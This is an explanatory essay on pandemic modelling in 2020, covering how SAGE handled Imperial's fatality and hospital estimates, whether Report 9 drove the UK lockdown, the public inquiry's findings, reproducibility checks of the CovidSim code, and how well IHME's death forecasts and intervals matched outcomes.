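Imperial published its first IFR estimate, 0.8–0.9% for China, on 10 February. Some members of SAGE and SPI-M-O questioned its reliability and whether it applied to Britain, and others thought it unwise to depend on a single group. In its consensus statement of 17 February, SPI-M-O called the IFR "difficult" to estimate and gave no number. SAGE agreed in principle on 27 February to use 1% for planning. SPI-M-O first gave a range, 0.5–1%, in a statement published after 1 March. By then, LSHTM had produced an estimate of 0.5% from the Diamond Princess. SAGE signed off the planning assumptions on 10 March.

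Ferguson calls the delay "clearly regrettable in retrospect" and blames the committees' insistence on comparable estimates from several independent groups. Infections doubling every four days would have increased 32-fold in the 20 days after his team published its estimate. But that estimate relied on test results from only 12 flights, and the second group's estimate was about half as large, so asking for it was more than a formality.

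In the same weeks, a committee settled on another estimate more quickly. On 1 March, health officials, doctors and modellers met at Imperial for three hours and agreed to assume, for planning, that 8% of infected people would need hospital care. Within two weeks, Imperial had cut this to 4.4%, and Ferguson says the true figure in the first wave was closer to 3%. He argues that rapid modelling works best when several groups do it at once, as a check on each other.

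The committees could have avoided much of the harm caused by waiting if they had passed on Imperial's estimate as one group's unconfirmed work. The disagreement over the infection fatality rate mattered less than it seemed to, because even a rate of 0.5% would mean about 265,000 deaths if 80% of the UK were infected.

SAGE adopted the 1% IFR as part of a "reasonable worst case", the term British emergency planners use for a bad but plausible outcome. According to its minutes of 3 March, SAGE advised that the real IFR was likely to be lower. Ferguson disagreed and repeatedly told SAGE that 1% was a likely value. He suspects that the label encouraged people in government to think that the projections would not come true, although he admits that he does not know in detail how they understood it. His conversations with officials made him uneasy, so at the SAGE meeting on 10 March he asked those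 from Number 10, the prime minister's office, whether they knew what an epidemic with 4,000–6,000 deaths a day would feel like.

Later that day, Ferguson followed this up with an email to Ben Warner, an adviser at Number 10, and attached an Imperial paper on when to introduce NPIs. Counsel to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry later told Whitty at a hearing that Ferguson had been extremely keen for the prime minister to see it. In the email, Ferguson wrote that the current plan was rational as long as the prime minister and cabinet understood and accepted what was likely to happen, and that the cure "could be worse than the disease". He did not ask for a lockdown. He most feared that the government would choose mitigation, find the consequences unacceptable and have to change policy mid-crisis. If ministers could not accept the projected deaths, he wrote, "that message needs to come down from the top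 now".

### Hospital limits and missing cases

A summary paper for SAGE warned on 3 March that, in the reasonable worst case, demand for beds would "greatly exceed supply" even with mitigation. The change of policy is usually attributed to later modelling, which showed that hospitals would collapse.

Imperial did raise one of its estimates sharply. On 1 March, the group of doctors and modellers assumed that 15% of hospital patients would need intensive care. By 14 March, reports from Italy and discussions with the NHS about its first patients had led Imperial to double this to 30%. But over the same two weeks it nearly halved the share of infected people who would need a hospital bed at all:

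8% × 15% = 1.2% of infected people needing intensive care

4.4% × 30% = 1.3% of infected people needing intensive care

So the two revisions almost cancel out. If Imperial's table of 2 March used the values agreed the day before, the revisions explain little of the rise in projected peak demand from 101,000 critical-care beds to 180,000 in Report 9, and something else must have changed too, perhaps the assumed length of stay.

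The NHS's position became much clearer at SAGE on 13 March, when Ferguson asked its representatives whether hospitals could cope under any of the mitigation scenarios, even after adding as many beds as possible. They said no. NHS staff had told him so informally before, but he had never heard them say it on the record at SAGE. He remembers the meeting as "sometimes tense and heated", though little of this shows in the minutes. Edmunds had brought a paper on using repeated lockdowns and tried to put it before the committee, but the minutes record SAGE as unanimous that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak.

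Some modellers had already begun to argue openly for suppression. Two days earlier, SPI-M-O had discussed a paper by Steven Riley, a colleague of Ferguson's at Imperial. Unlike CovidSim, Riley's model allowed frightened people to reduce their contacts voluntarily, but mitigation still looked dangerous. In his scenarios, voluntary caution stretched the epidemic to as long as 18 months, and between 400,000 and 1.7 million people died, partly because he assumed that the IFR would rise four- or fivefold once the NHS was overwhelmed. Ferguson thought that these assumptions were hard to defend and that past epidemics had not lasted that long. He also disagreed with Riley about how far scientists should campaign for a policy. He noted that the IFR did later rise in overstretched health systems, though by less than Riley had assumed.

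Britain badly underestimated how many people had the virus. Until March it tested mostly travellers with symptoms and their contacts. SAGE's minutes of 11 February record that all eight people with confirmed infections had caught the virus abroad. Ferguson objected that this was bound to be true, because Britain generally tested only people who had travelled. In his email of 21 February, he urged the government to assume that the virus was spreading in Britain until surveillance showed otherwise.

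On 6 March, the modellers received their first detailed list of cases. It included only eight with no link to travel, three of them in hospital. By 11 March, the list had 43 such cases, with 16 in hospital. On 16 March, Imperial received the first data from a new system in which hospitals reported their patients every day. It showed 350 COVID-19 patients on 13 March, even though many hospitals had not yet reported. By 21 March, there were 2,156.

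Epidemic growth cannot explain such an increase. If there had been 16 patients on 11 March, and the number had doubled every three days, there would have been about 160 ten days later. Ferguson concludes that the earlier list missed more than 90% of hospital cases, and that the epidemic was about two weeks further on than the list suggested. On 10 March, SAGE had worked backwards from severe cases and deaths to estimate that the UK had thousands of cases, perhaps 5,000 to 10,000. Ferguson now considers even that a substantial underestimate, because many deaths from COVID-19 had probably gone unrecognised.

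The growth rate was also in dispute. On 20 March, SPI-M-O put the doubling time at three to five days. Ferguson thought it was about four, while others argued for three. He says that infections in Report 9's main scenario doubled every 4.2 days, faster than the five days suggested by a simple calculation from its R0 and generation time. The larger error was in the timing of the simulated epidemic. By 22 March, hospitals had recorded more than 400 new intensive care cases in a week, the highest trigger for suppression that the team had simulated.

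### Whether Report 9 caused the lockdown

The dates make the established account of the government's early COVID-19 policy difficult to accept as it stands. According to that account, which the New Statesman summarises, the government planned to let the virus spread until the population reached herd immunity, but public revulsion and a frightening report from Imperial forced it to change course.

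| March 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 | NHS representatives tell SAGE that hospitals cannot cope under any mitigation scenario |
| 14 | Imperial sends officials slides for Vallance comparing hospital demand under mitigation and suppression |
| 15 | Senior ministers meet and, Ferguson believes, see the slides; his team completes Report 9 |
| 16 | Imperial gives Report 9 to the government and SAGE, then publishes it at 5 pm; SAGE advises stronger measures; the government announces new voluntary restrictions |
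| 18 | The government announces that schools in England will close |
| 20 | SPI-M-O agrees that London's hospitals could exceed surge capacity within two weeks |
| 23 | SAGE agrees that further measures are needed, especially in London; the government announces the lockdown |

Ferguson says that Report 9 reflected a decision the government had in essence already made on 15 March. His team wrote it partly because of growing public pressure to publish the modelling. But officials had seen its main findings before publication, in the slides and in an email to Whitty and Vallance about the restrictions needed to keep intensive care within capacity. The report was therefore published too late to start the change of policy, but the modelling behind it probably contributed.

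LSHTM also supplied modelling, and its simpler compartmental model gave very similar results to Imperial's CovidSim, so SAGE would probably have received the same warning if CovidSim had never existed. Many other European countries had turned to suppression before Britain, and nearly all of them had already closed their schools when Britain did.

The evidence that Report 9 caused the lockdown itself, a week later, is weaker still. The report's strictest package was closer to the measures the prime minister announced between 16 and 20 March than to a lockdown. *SAGE discussion on London lockdown, 18 March 2020* (2020) shows that the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the government's work, had asked for health and behavioural advice on going further, up to a lockdown. Imperial presented no new work at SAGE on 23 March. Ferguson thinks the forecast for London's hospitals was pivotal,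 and his version of it simply projected admissions at their current rate of growth. However, he was not present when ministers discussed the lockdown, so he is inferring what persuaded them.

In the United States, the report's projection of 2.2 million deaths became a benchmark for the government's performance. President Donald Trump cited it on 29 March, when he extended the federal advice on social distancing to the end of April and said that holding deaths to around 100,000 would be a very good job. Two days later, the White House showed a chart projecting 1.5–2.2 million deaths without intervention and 100,000–240,000 with it. Almost any policy would look like a success against the 2.2 million figure, because it assumed that nobody would change their behaviour, which Ferguson and colleagues had called unlikely.

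### What the public inquiry concluded

Hallett published the inquiry's findings on political decision-making in November 2025. She rejected the claim that the UK's four governments were wrong to impose a lockdown on 23 March, according to The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine. She found that they had "clear and compelling advice" to do so, and that without a lockdown the growth in transmission would have caused an unacceptable loss of life. But she held that the lockdown had become inevitable only because of the governments' own acts and omissions. In *Module 2 Report*, the statement that accompanied the findings, she added that the inquiry was not advocating lockdowns.

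The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* (2025) reports that the inquiry also found a lockdown might have been avoidable if voluntary measures, such as social distancing and household isolation, had begun before 16 March. The inquiry estimated that locking down a week late led to 23,000 more deaths in England. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports that the inquiry criticised "misleading assurances" from the health department and a widespread belief that the UK was well prepared. The inquiry concluded that by the time ministers first considered a compulsory lockdown, it was already too late to avoid one.

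Hallett blamed scientific advisers as well as politicians. The BBC reports that she found containment had failed by 12 March, but that the advisers had not recommended a change because they did not know how widely the virus had spread. She also criticised Whitty for not wanting the UK to be the first country to abandon containment, and for preferring to wait until the World Health Organization accepted that there was a pandemic. She called this "the wrong approach" given how far the virus had spread.

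SAGE's minutes of 5 March, by contrast, recorded that there were "no scientific grounds" to move away from containment. At the same meeting, SAGE acknowledged for the first time that the virus was spreading within the UK. Ferguson disagreed with the statement about containment. He recalls, though he is not certain, that Whitty was uncomfortable about the UK going first in Europe. If so, the minutes presented a judgement about diplomacy and public policy as a scientific finding.

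Ferguson's main complaint about the government is that SAGE had little idea what ministers were trying to achieve, or whether they had any objectives at all. If ministers had said at the outset that they would not allow demand to exceed NHS capacity, he argues, SAGE might have reached its conclusions about suppression "a little faster". By late February he felt that the government was relying on SAGE to identify the best policy without telling it how to weigh deaths against economic and social harm. In his view, nobody had systematically compared the harm from overreacting with the harm from doing too little.

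The inquiry's account of how advice passed through government supports part of this complaint. SAGE was designed for short emergencies, but it met 105 times in two years and drew on more than 350 scientists. In mid-March 2020, the government set up new ministerial groups to manage the response, and Vallance told the inquiry that it then became "less clear" how scientific advice was reaching them. He said the committees that replaced them in May were better at asking and framing questions. Hallett concluded that SAGE should have a clear and consistent reporting line from the start of any future emergency.

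An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) disputed the inquiry's verdict on the lockdown. It objected that the "clear and compelling advice" had come from Imperial's models, so the inquiry was relying on the very projections in dispute. This is a fair objection to any claim about how many people would have died without a lockdown. It is less persuasive against the claim that ministers had good reason to act on 23 March. By then they also had daily counts of hospital patients, which showed, without CovidSim, that cases were rising fast enough to fill London's intensive care units within two weeks.

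## Tests of the model itself: rerunning the code and varying the inputs

By 23 March, ministers could have justified a lockdown from hospital counts alone, but CovidSim was still "arguably the most talked-about computational model" of the pandemic, according to the University of Cambridge. Outsiders could first run it in April 2020. Some looked for mistakes in the code. Others changed the inputs to see how much the results changed, which Ferguson's team had had little time to do before publishing. Critics also disputed how fast the epidemic had been doubling, which would have affected the results of any model the government might have used.

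### The release and the complaints

Imperial did not publish the code alongside Report 9. Ferguson describes the program behind the report as "relatively monolithic" C code. After the report came out, Microsoft and GitHub, a website for sharing code, helped his team refactor the program (reorganise it without changing what it calculates). Imperial put the new version online in April, with example inputs and automated tests to catch unintended changes. The inputs and scripts for reproducing Report 9 followed soon after.

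The release therefore let outsiders inspect a successor to the March program. Derek Jones, a software engineer, had suspected this. In *Accuracy of COVID modeling code*, a message sent to a system safety mailing list on 6 May, Jones (2020) called the detailed model probably "very new" and asked for people with the right expertise to review it. He had had little luck finding reviewers for earlier models.

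Other engineers were ruder. *Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts* (Chawla, 2020), a news story in Nature, quotes a blogger who thought the code looked "horrible" but expected no better from scientists, since they seldom specialise in software. Nature's summary of the story adds the phrase "a buggy mess". John Carmack, a well-known video game developer who spent a few weeks helping Imperial tidy the code, was kinder. He said that it had done better under automated analysis than a lot of more modern code, and that the bugs were generally in parts of the program that no run used. Carmack was working with Imperial, which published his remarks, so he is not impartial, but he is right that a bug in code that never runs cannot change a result.

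One hostile review, quoted in May on a mathematicians' web forum, suggested defunding all academic epidemiology and leaving such work to insurers. The reviewer argued that insurers employ managers to decide whether a model is accurate enough for real-world use. The bugs did not justify so drastic a step, but the point about managers has some merit, because the people who presented the main results to SAGE in February 2020 were summarising their own teams' work.

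### Different results from the same seed

One of the bugs did affect results. CovidSim uses random numbers to determine who infects whom. Computers normally produce such numbers by calculating a fixed sequence from a chosen value, called the seed. Two runs with the same seed and the same inputs should therefore produce the same epidemic, person by person.

Users at Edinburgh found that repeated runs of the code gave different results. Imperial replied that some variation was normal when the program ran on several processor cores, since the cores may finish their tasks in a different order each time. Edinburgh then reported the same problem with a single core. Holsti (2020), a programmer who summarised the exchange on a discussion group, calls Imperial's first answer "sloppy" but natural. The fault depended on an option for storing data tables, and Imperial found and fixed it.

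Programmers need repeatable runs to find bugs. Without them, someone who changes a line of code and gets a different death toll cannot tell whether the change or chance caused it. The fault matters less for the policy conclusions, as long as the unwanted variation was no larger than the ordinary variation between seeds. Rice and colleagues put the variation between seeds at about 5% of deaths, while demand for intensive care under mitigation was projected to exceed capacity many times over. Still, users found a fault that the authors had missed and at first explained away, which is a reason to expect other faults.

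### What CODECHECK certified

Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, had co-founded the code-rerunning scheme CODECHECK the year before. He repeated all the CovidSim simulations on a high-performance computer at Cambridge, with help from Kacper Kornet, according to DAMTP, the university's department of applied mathematics and theoretical physics. The certificate is dated 29 May (CODECHECK, 2020), and the press reported it in early June.

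Each run produced a file of results. Eglen condensed these files with two scripts that Ferguson had supplied, and the summaries were identical to Ferguson's own. His numbers differed slightly from those in Report 9, mostly by less than 5%. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* gives three reasons for the differences: the new code always produces the same result from the same seed, the population data had changed slightly, and Eglen's figures were averages of ten runs, whereas Report 9 used a single run.

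The identical summaries show that the released program behaves the same way on someone else's computer. The close match with Report 9 is more informative because it makes it unlikely that the seed bug or the rewriting changed the March results by more than a few per cent. But if the March program contained a mistake that survived the rewriting, both versions would give the same wrong number. Eglen also did not review the epidemiology, as the University of Cambridge said at the time.

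Imperial was less careful about this distinction when Eglen certified one of its later models, of the US epidemic. Imperial College London's *United States COVID-19 model passes Codecheck* says that his analysis confirmed the code's "reproducibility and quality". Rerunning a program is good evidence that its results are reproducible, but weak evidence of the code's quality.

### How other models fared

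Most modelling papers of the period would have failed even this limited test. In *Reproducibility of COVID-era infectious disease models*, Henderson, Hickson and colleagues (2024) examined 100 randomly chosen papers and the 100 most cited, all released between January 2020 and August 2022. About three quarters of the random sample and all of the most cited papers concerned COVID-19.

For each paper, they created two clean virtual computers, one running Windows and the other Linux. They followed whatever instructions came with the code and corrected trivial faults, such as a misplaced file. They set no time limit, and some programs ran for weeks.

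| Papers | Random 100 | Most cited 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Provided a working link to code | 19 | 48 |
| All main results reproduced | 4 | 11 |
| Some results reproduced | 8 | 22 |
| Code available, nothing reproduced | 7 | 15 |

Most of the papers failed because their authors had not shared any code. When code was available, Henderson and colleagues reproduced at least one result about two thirds of the time. The code was often missing the part that drew the figures or a custom script the rest depended on. It was very rare for a program to run and produce numbers that differed from the published ones.

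More effort also brings more success. Heather, Monks and colleagues (2025), in *On the reproducibility of discrete-event simulation studies in health research*, spent up to 28 hours on each of eight health service models with public code, rewriting parts where necessary. They fully reproduced four and partly reproduced the rest, though eight hand-picked models are too few to support a general success rate. An adviser who receives a model on Sunday and has to brief ministers on Monday cannot spend 28 hours getting it to run. Authors can spare others most of that work. For another Imperial paper, on the effects of NPIs in Europe, the authors supplied all the code and a ready-made software environment. Eglen (2020), who checked the paper, calls the reproduction "straightforward" in *CODECHECK certificate 2020-011*, although it took several hours of computing.

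By June 2020, CovidSim was more reproducible than nearly all the models in Henderson and colleagues' random sample. They caution that reproducibility by itself is "not a meaningful marker of study validity", because mistakes can enter when researchers design a model, write its equations or turn those equations into code.

Verification means checking that the code solves the equations correctly. Ferguson says that modellers can rarely prove this except for the simplest models, so they use indirect tests. One is to simplify a model until they can work out the answer another way. For example, if everyone in a simulation mixes at random and R0 is 2.4, about 88% of people should catch the virus, according to the final-size equation. Another is to give several models the same inputs and compare the results.

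SPI-M-O relied mainly on comparing independently built models, which it treated as a form of validation. For a later report covering every country, Ferguson's team replaced CovidSim with a simpler compartmental model and got almost identical results for the UK. This is a better defence of Report 9 than the CODECHECK certificate, because a coding error in CovidSim is unlikely to appear in a different program. But comparing models does not reveal an omission they all share. None of the models SPI-M-O used before 23 March explicitly represented care homes or spread within hospitals, so comparing them could not have shown how many people would die in care homes.

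### Varying the inputs

Report 9 tried several values of R0 and several triggers for starting and stopping restrictions. Ferguson says CovidSim needed too much computing power for his team to do much more in the time available. With more time, he says, they would have tried a wider range of assumptions about how well NPIs worked, "most notably social distancing and household quarantine", for which there was little evidence.

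This kind of omission is common. Swallow, Birrell and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in estimation, uncertainty quantification and elicitation for pandemic modelling*, report that modellers often do not include sensitivity analysis as a routine part of estimation. For slow simulations, they recommend a shortcut called an emulator:

1. The modeller runs the full simulation for a limited number of carefully chosen combinations of inputs.
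2. A statistical method fits a smooth function to the results.
3. This function, the emulator, predicts what the simulation would produce for combinations that nobody has run, and estimates its own error.
4. The modeller checks the predictions against some further runs of the simulation.

An emulator typically runs thousands of times faster than the simulation, or even more, so a modeller can vary many inputs at once. Engineers and climate scientists know these methods well, but Swallow and colleagues found few examples in epidemic modelling.

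A team led by Peter Coveney, a chemist and computer scientist, applied techniques from weather and climate modelling to CovidSim. They found that small changes in the inputs could lead to very large changes in the outcomes, according to Amsterdam Science Park's *Methods known from climate science can make Covid-19 models more robust* (2020). Edeling and colleagues published the work in Nature Computational Science in 2021.

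That sounds fatal to Report 9, but it depends on which outcome one is interested in. A useful measure is the percentage by which an output changes when an input changes by 1%. For deaths and the IFR, the answer is 1%, since projected deaths are proportional to the IFR. For the share of people infected when nobody takes any precautions, it is smaller. Differentiating the final-size equation, z = 1 − exp(−R0·z), gives

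dz/dR0 = z(1 − z) / (1 − R0(1 − z))

With R0 at 2.4, the model has an unchecked epidemic infecting 88% of people, and a 1% rise in R0 increases that share by only about 0.4%. An error in R0 therefore causes a proportionally smaller error in the total toll, because the epidemic runs out of people to infect.

Early in an epidemic, infections grow in proportion to exp(g·t), where g is the daily growth rate and t is the number of days. A 1% error in g therefore becomes an error of about g·t per cent in the number of infections. If infections double every four days, g is about 0.17, so after 30 days the error has grown to about 5%.

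Suppression is more sensitive still, because its success depends on whether R is above or below 1. Suppose that a package of measures prevents 60% of transmission:

R0 = 2.4: R = 0.4 × 2.4 = 0.96, so infections fall

R0 = 2.6: R = 0.4 × 2.6 = 1.04, so infections rise

Here an 8% difference in R0 determines whether the policy works at all. Report 9 contains a real example, in which the suppression package without school closure kept intensive care demand within capacity when R0 was 2.0 but not when it was 2.4. Coveney's finding is therefore a weak objection to the 510,000 deaths that Report 9 projected for an unchecked epidemic, but a much stronger one to the precise death tolls in its suppression tables.

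A sensitivity analysis also covers only the values the modeller thinks to try. Report 9 tried values of R0 up to 2.6. Ferguson's team later estimated R0 at 2.8 to 3, using hospital data from 16–23 March. He says the higher estimate made little difference to the projections for unmitigated and mitigated epidemics, but meant that only the report's most intensive package of measures could be expected to push R below 1. To stop an epidemic, a country has to prevent 58% of transmission if R0 is 2.4, and 67% if it is 3.

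Changing the inputs also cannot repair a model with the wrong structure. Swallow and colleagues call the remaining gap between a model and reality "model discrepancy", and warn that ignoring it produces estimates that are too confident. They describe a method called history matching that can sometimes expose the problem. The modeller rules out every combination of inputs whose results are too far from the data, after allowing for known errors. If this rules out every combination, either the model is wrong or the modeller has allowed too little for its imperfections. But the method needs data, and Ferguson's team had matched the simulated epidemic in Great Britain to 20 deaths by 14 March, a total that a great many combinations of inputs could have produced.

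### Rerunning the school closure result

Outsiders also used the released code to investigate the results. In June 2020, four physicists at Edinburgh posted a preprint, *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9*. Their later BMJ paper (Rice et al.) explained that closing schools could raise deaths in the model because it postponed infections to a deadlier wave. Readers could see the increase in the original tables but needed the program to find its cause.

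This explains the model's result, but one of the model's inputs turned out to be wrong. Ferguson's team had no data on infection by age, so they assumed that children were as easy to infect as adults. Ferguson now says this was untrue of children under 14 in the first wave, so the model probably overestimated how much closing schools, especially primary schools, reduced transmission. If closing schools prevents fewer infections at first, it also leaves fewer people to infect in later waves, so the model probably overestimated the extra deaths too. Researchers needed data on who was catching the virus to find this error, because rerunning the program or varying R0 could not have revealed it.

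### How fast the epidemic was doubling

Some critics accuse SAGE of a more basic error than any in CovidSim. They say that until 23 March it assumed the epidemic was doubling every five or six days, when the data showed it doubling about every three. Thomas House, a professor at the University of Manchester, complained of "multiple serious errors in models and estimates presented to the Government" without specifying them. Ferguson guesses that House meant the doubling time as one of these errors.

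The longer figure was consistent with most of the early literature and with the R0 and generation time that Imperial had taken from Wuhan. But there had been signs of faster growth. On 28 January, according to the meeting's minutes, Ferguson told NERVTAG, a committee that advises the government on respiratory viruses, that cases in China seemed to be doubling every three to four days. He added that delays in confirming cases made the trend hard to read.

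Ferguson replies that the true doubling time in mid-March was between 3.7 and 4.2 days, "within the range explored by Report 9". He thinks the three-day figure came from reading too much into case counts. Confirmed UK cases rose from 319 on 9 March to 1,543 on 16 March, which implies a doubling time of 3.1 days. But those are running totals by date of report, and testing was expanding rapidly. The UK averaged 1,956 tests a day in the week of 2–8 March and 5,255 a day in the following week, a doubling about every five days. Testing was also shifting from travellers to hospital patients. The growth in testing and the change in who was tested probably account for some of the rise in confirmed cases.

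Ferguson prefers the daily number of patients newly diagnosed in English hospitals, which doubled every 3.7 days between 16 and 22 March. If incubation took five days and admission followed four days after first symptoms, this reflects the growth of infections between 7 and 13 March. These figures are better evidence than the case counts, but they are not decisive, because Ferguson considers a single week too short for a reliable estimate and recommends at least two. About 10% of hospital trusts were also missing from the data before 21 March, and if they began reporting during the week, growth would look faster than it was.

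His claim about Report 9's range is nearly right. In the report's simulations, infections doubled every 5 days with an R0 of 2.0, every 4.2 days with 2.4 and every 3.8 days with 2.6. The lower end of his own estimate, 3.7 days, falls just outside that range. But the team had chosen the R0 of 2.6 to match British cases from 28 February to 12 March, which were doubling every 3.8 days. So the most direct estimate available for Britain became the fastest scenario in the report, while the best-known results came from a slower one. Ferguson attributes part of the faster growth to a mutation in the European form of the virus that was absent in Wuhan, so no estimate from Wuhan data could have included it.

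Report 9's range does not refute the charge against SAGE. SAGE concluded on 23 March that the epidemic was growing faster than it had thought, which supports the critics' main point even if a three-day doubling time was too short. The table shows how much a committee would misjudge the epidemic's growth during a delay if it used the wrong doubling time. Each figure comes from the formula 2^(days waited ÷ doubling time).

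| Doubling time | Growth in one week | Growth in two weeks | Time for a 32-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 2.2 times | 5.0 times | 30 days |
| 5 days | 2.6 times | 7.0 times | 25 days |
| 4.2 days | 3.2 times | 10 times | 21 days |
| 3.7 days | 3.7 times | 14 times | 18.5 days |
| 3 days | 5.0 times | 25 times | 15 days |

A week's delay multiplies infections by 2.6 if they double every five days and by 5.0 if they double every three. An adviser who thought infections were doubling every six days, when they were actually doubling every three, would see two weeks' expected growth happen in one. On Ferguson's figures the mistake is smaller but still serious, since a week's delay would multiply infections by 3.2 to 3.7.

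A larger error was underestimating how far the epidemic had already progressed. Ferguson thinks it was about two weeks further along than the early case list suggested. With a doubling time of four days, that means about 11 times as many infections. Assuming a doubling time of five days instead of four would make a two-week projection too low by a factor of only 1.6. But the two errors were connected, because SAGE had estimated case numbers partly by working backwards from deaths, which gives too low a figure if the assumed doubling time is too long.

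## Forecasts and projections compared with what happened

Checking a model's code and inputs can show that its results are fragile, but showing that they are wrong requires comparing them with what happened. This is easiest for short-term forecasts of deaths, because the outcome is known within weeks and changes in policy or behaviour can do little to alter it. Most people who will die of COVID-19 in the next fortnight are already infected.

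According to Schroeder, a White House official cited the IHME model at a press briefing on 29 March 2020, and it soon became one of the most widely used in the United States. Its projections assumed strict social distancing, so they were not pure forecasts, but that assumption hardly affects a forecast of the next day's deaths.

### A bell curve fitted to deaths

IHME published its first projections on 26 March to help hospitals prepare for a surge of patients. It worked from deaths because testing was too uneven for case counts to be reliable. Aravkin (2020), one of the modellers, explains that IHME's S-shaped curve for total deaths was the cumulative form of a bell curve. Daily deaths therefore had to rise and fall in the shape of a bell:

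deaths on day t = κ × exp(−ω × (t − μ)² / 2)

Here κ is the number of deaths on the worst day, μ is the date of that day, and ω controls how steep the curve is.

Most American states had too few deaths for IHME to estimate these three numbers reliably, so it borrowed information from elsewhere, mainly from Wuhan, where the first wave had ended. It linked the height or timing of a state's peak to how long the virus had spread there unchecked. A day with only one of four distancing measures in force counted as two thirds of a day of unchecked spread, a day with two as one third, and a day with three or four as zero. IHME admitted that these weights were arbitrary.

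The bell shape caused more trouble than the weights. On a bell curve, deaths fall as fast as they rose, but real epidemics are not symmetric in this way. In the simple compartmental model, infections grow at a rate of γ·(R − 1) when almost everyone is susceptible. If R is 2.4 before a lockdown and 0.8 during it, infections rise at 1.4γ and then fall at 0.2γ, one-seventh as fast.

The fall on a bell curve also gets steeper every day. The table compares a bell curve with a steady decline, starting from a peak of 2,000 deaths a day. (The bell curve has a standard deviation of ten days, and the steady decline halves deaths every two weeks.)

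| Days after the peak | Daily deaths, bell curve | Daily deaths, steady decline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,210 | 1,220 |
| 20 | 270 | 740 |
| 30 | 22 | 450 |
| 40 | Fewer than 1 | 280 |

Ten days after the peak, nobody could tell from the data whether deaths were following a bell curve or a steady decline. By day 30, the steady decline would have 20 times as many deaths as the bell curve. IHME's first projection had US deaths falling below ten a day by the first week of June, but hundreds of Americans were still dying every day then. Aravkin says that as more data came in, the team saw that many peaks were lopsided or wider than a bell curve, and it began adding several staggered bell curves together.

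Epidemiologists had objected to IHME's method almost immediately. Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020), in *Caution Warranted*, called it "a statistical model with no epidemiologic basis" and compared it to Farr's law, a nineteenth-century idea that epidemics follow a bell curve. In 1990, two researchers used Farr's law to project a total of about 200,000 AIDS cases in the United States, but the count had passed 500,000 by the end of 1995. Jewell and colleagues also doubted that distancing would work equally well everywhere, and noted that IHME's projection for New York had risen from 10,243 deaths to 15,546 in three days. KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed* also described the model's results as changing unpredictably.

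The largest jump came on 4 May, when IHME switched to its hybrid model. Its projection of US deaths by early August rose from 72,433 to nearly 135,000. The new 95% interval, 95,092 to 242,890, was entirely above the old projection, according to figures in GeekWire's *COVID-19 death projection*. More than 68,000 Americans had already died, so the old projection implied only about 4,400 more deaths in three months, while the country was recording that many every few days.

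In a press release that day, IHME (2020) attributed the increase to people moving around more and to the easing of restrictions expected in 31 states. Two weeks later, IHME's *Why our COVID-19 total death projections for the United States* (2020) still gave the end of strict distancing as the main reason, but added that peaks were flatter and longer than expected. IHME was then acknowledging that the model had the wrong shape, as well as that an assumption had failed.

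The timing favours the second explanation, at least for the early errors. Before the end of April, the country passed the 60,000 deaths that IHME had projected for the whole first wave. The first states began to reopen only in late April, so reopening can have caused hardly any of those deaths. Either the curve was wrong or American restrictions were working less well than Wuhan's. Schroeder's defence, that the projection's conditions never held, explains deaths in June better than deaths in April.

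IHME's first central estimate was 81,000 total deaths in the United States, with an interval of 38,000 to 162,000. The country had recorded roughly 156,000 deaths by early August, which was within the interval, so the interval was a better guide than the central estimate that made the headlines.

### How often deaths fell outside the intervals

Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning as We Go*, a preprint mainly from the University of Sydney and Northwestern University, compared IHME's 95% intervals for each state with the deaths reported. These were forecasts for the very next day:

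| Date | States below the interval | Inside it | Above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | 47% | 27% | 26% |
| 31 March | 16% | 33% | 51% |
| 1 April | 37% | 24% | 39% |
| 2 April | 29% | 49% | 22% |
| 17 April | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 May | 47% | 45% | 8% |

On the first four days, the outcome fell outside the interval in between 51% and 76% of states, instead of the expected 5%. Forecasts did not reliably improve as the day approached. For 1 April, the interval contained the outcome in 43% of states when the forecast was made three days ahead, 37% two days ahead and 24% one day ahead.

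Some of these misses probably reflect irregular reporting, since the errors changed direction from one day to the next and epidemics do not. An epidemic model can't predict when an office will clear a backlog of death certificates, but its intervals for reported deaths have to allow for backlogs, and IHME's were too narrow. In May, IHME began smoothing the data before fitting its model. Marchant and colleagues objected that this produces intervals for the trend, while hospitals need to prepare for the actual number of patients.

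The statistical method made the early intervals narrower still. Woody, Tec and colleagues explain in *Projections for first-wave COVID-19 deaths across the US using social-distancing measures* (2020) that IHME fitted running totals of deaths as if each day's error were independent. But today's total is yesterday's total plus today's deaths, so any error in yesterday's total carries over. Twenty days of totals therefore contain much less independent information than the method assumed, so it exaggerated how precisely the data determined the curve.

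Woody and colleagues built a similar bell-curve model that instead used daily deaths and mobile-phone data on people's movements. In a test of forecasts two weeks ahead, its average error was 13.2 deaths per state per day, against 22.8 for IHME's model, and 98% of outcomes fell within its 95% intervals. They were evaluating their own model, but the result suggests curve-fitting could work for short periods. They did not use it to project more than two or three weeks ahead.

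From 5 April, IHME used its past errors to set the width of its intervals. It measured those errors by repeatedly refitting the model to shortened versions of the data and recording how far each forecast missed. This is a sensible method, and coverage, the share of outcomes inside the intervals, improved greatly. But Marchant and colleagues found that the intervals were much wider and the central forecasts no more accurate. When IHME narrowed its intervals again in May, coverage fell sharply.

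### Scoring an interval

Coverage is a poor measure by itself, because a forecaster can achieve 100% by always predicting between zero and a million deaths. Statisticians therefore use the interval score, which penalises both width and misses. For an interval from *l* to *u*, it is

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome misses the interval

Here α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside, so for a 95% interval α is 0.05 and each death beyond the interval costs 40 points. A lower score is better. Suppose that 260 people die in a week for which two forecasters gave 95% intervals:

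Interval 100–200: 100 + 40 × 60 = 2,500

Interval 50–300: 250 + 0 = 250

The cautious forecaster does ten times better. If 150 people had died, the scores would have been 100 and 250, and the bolder forecaster would have done better.

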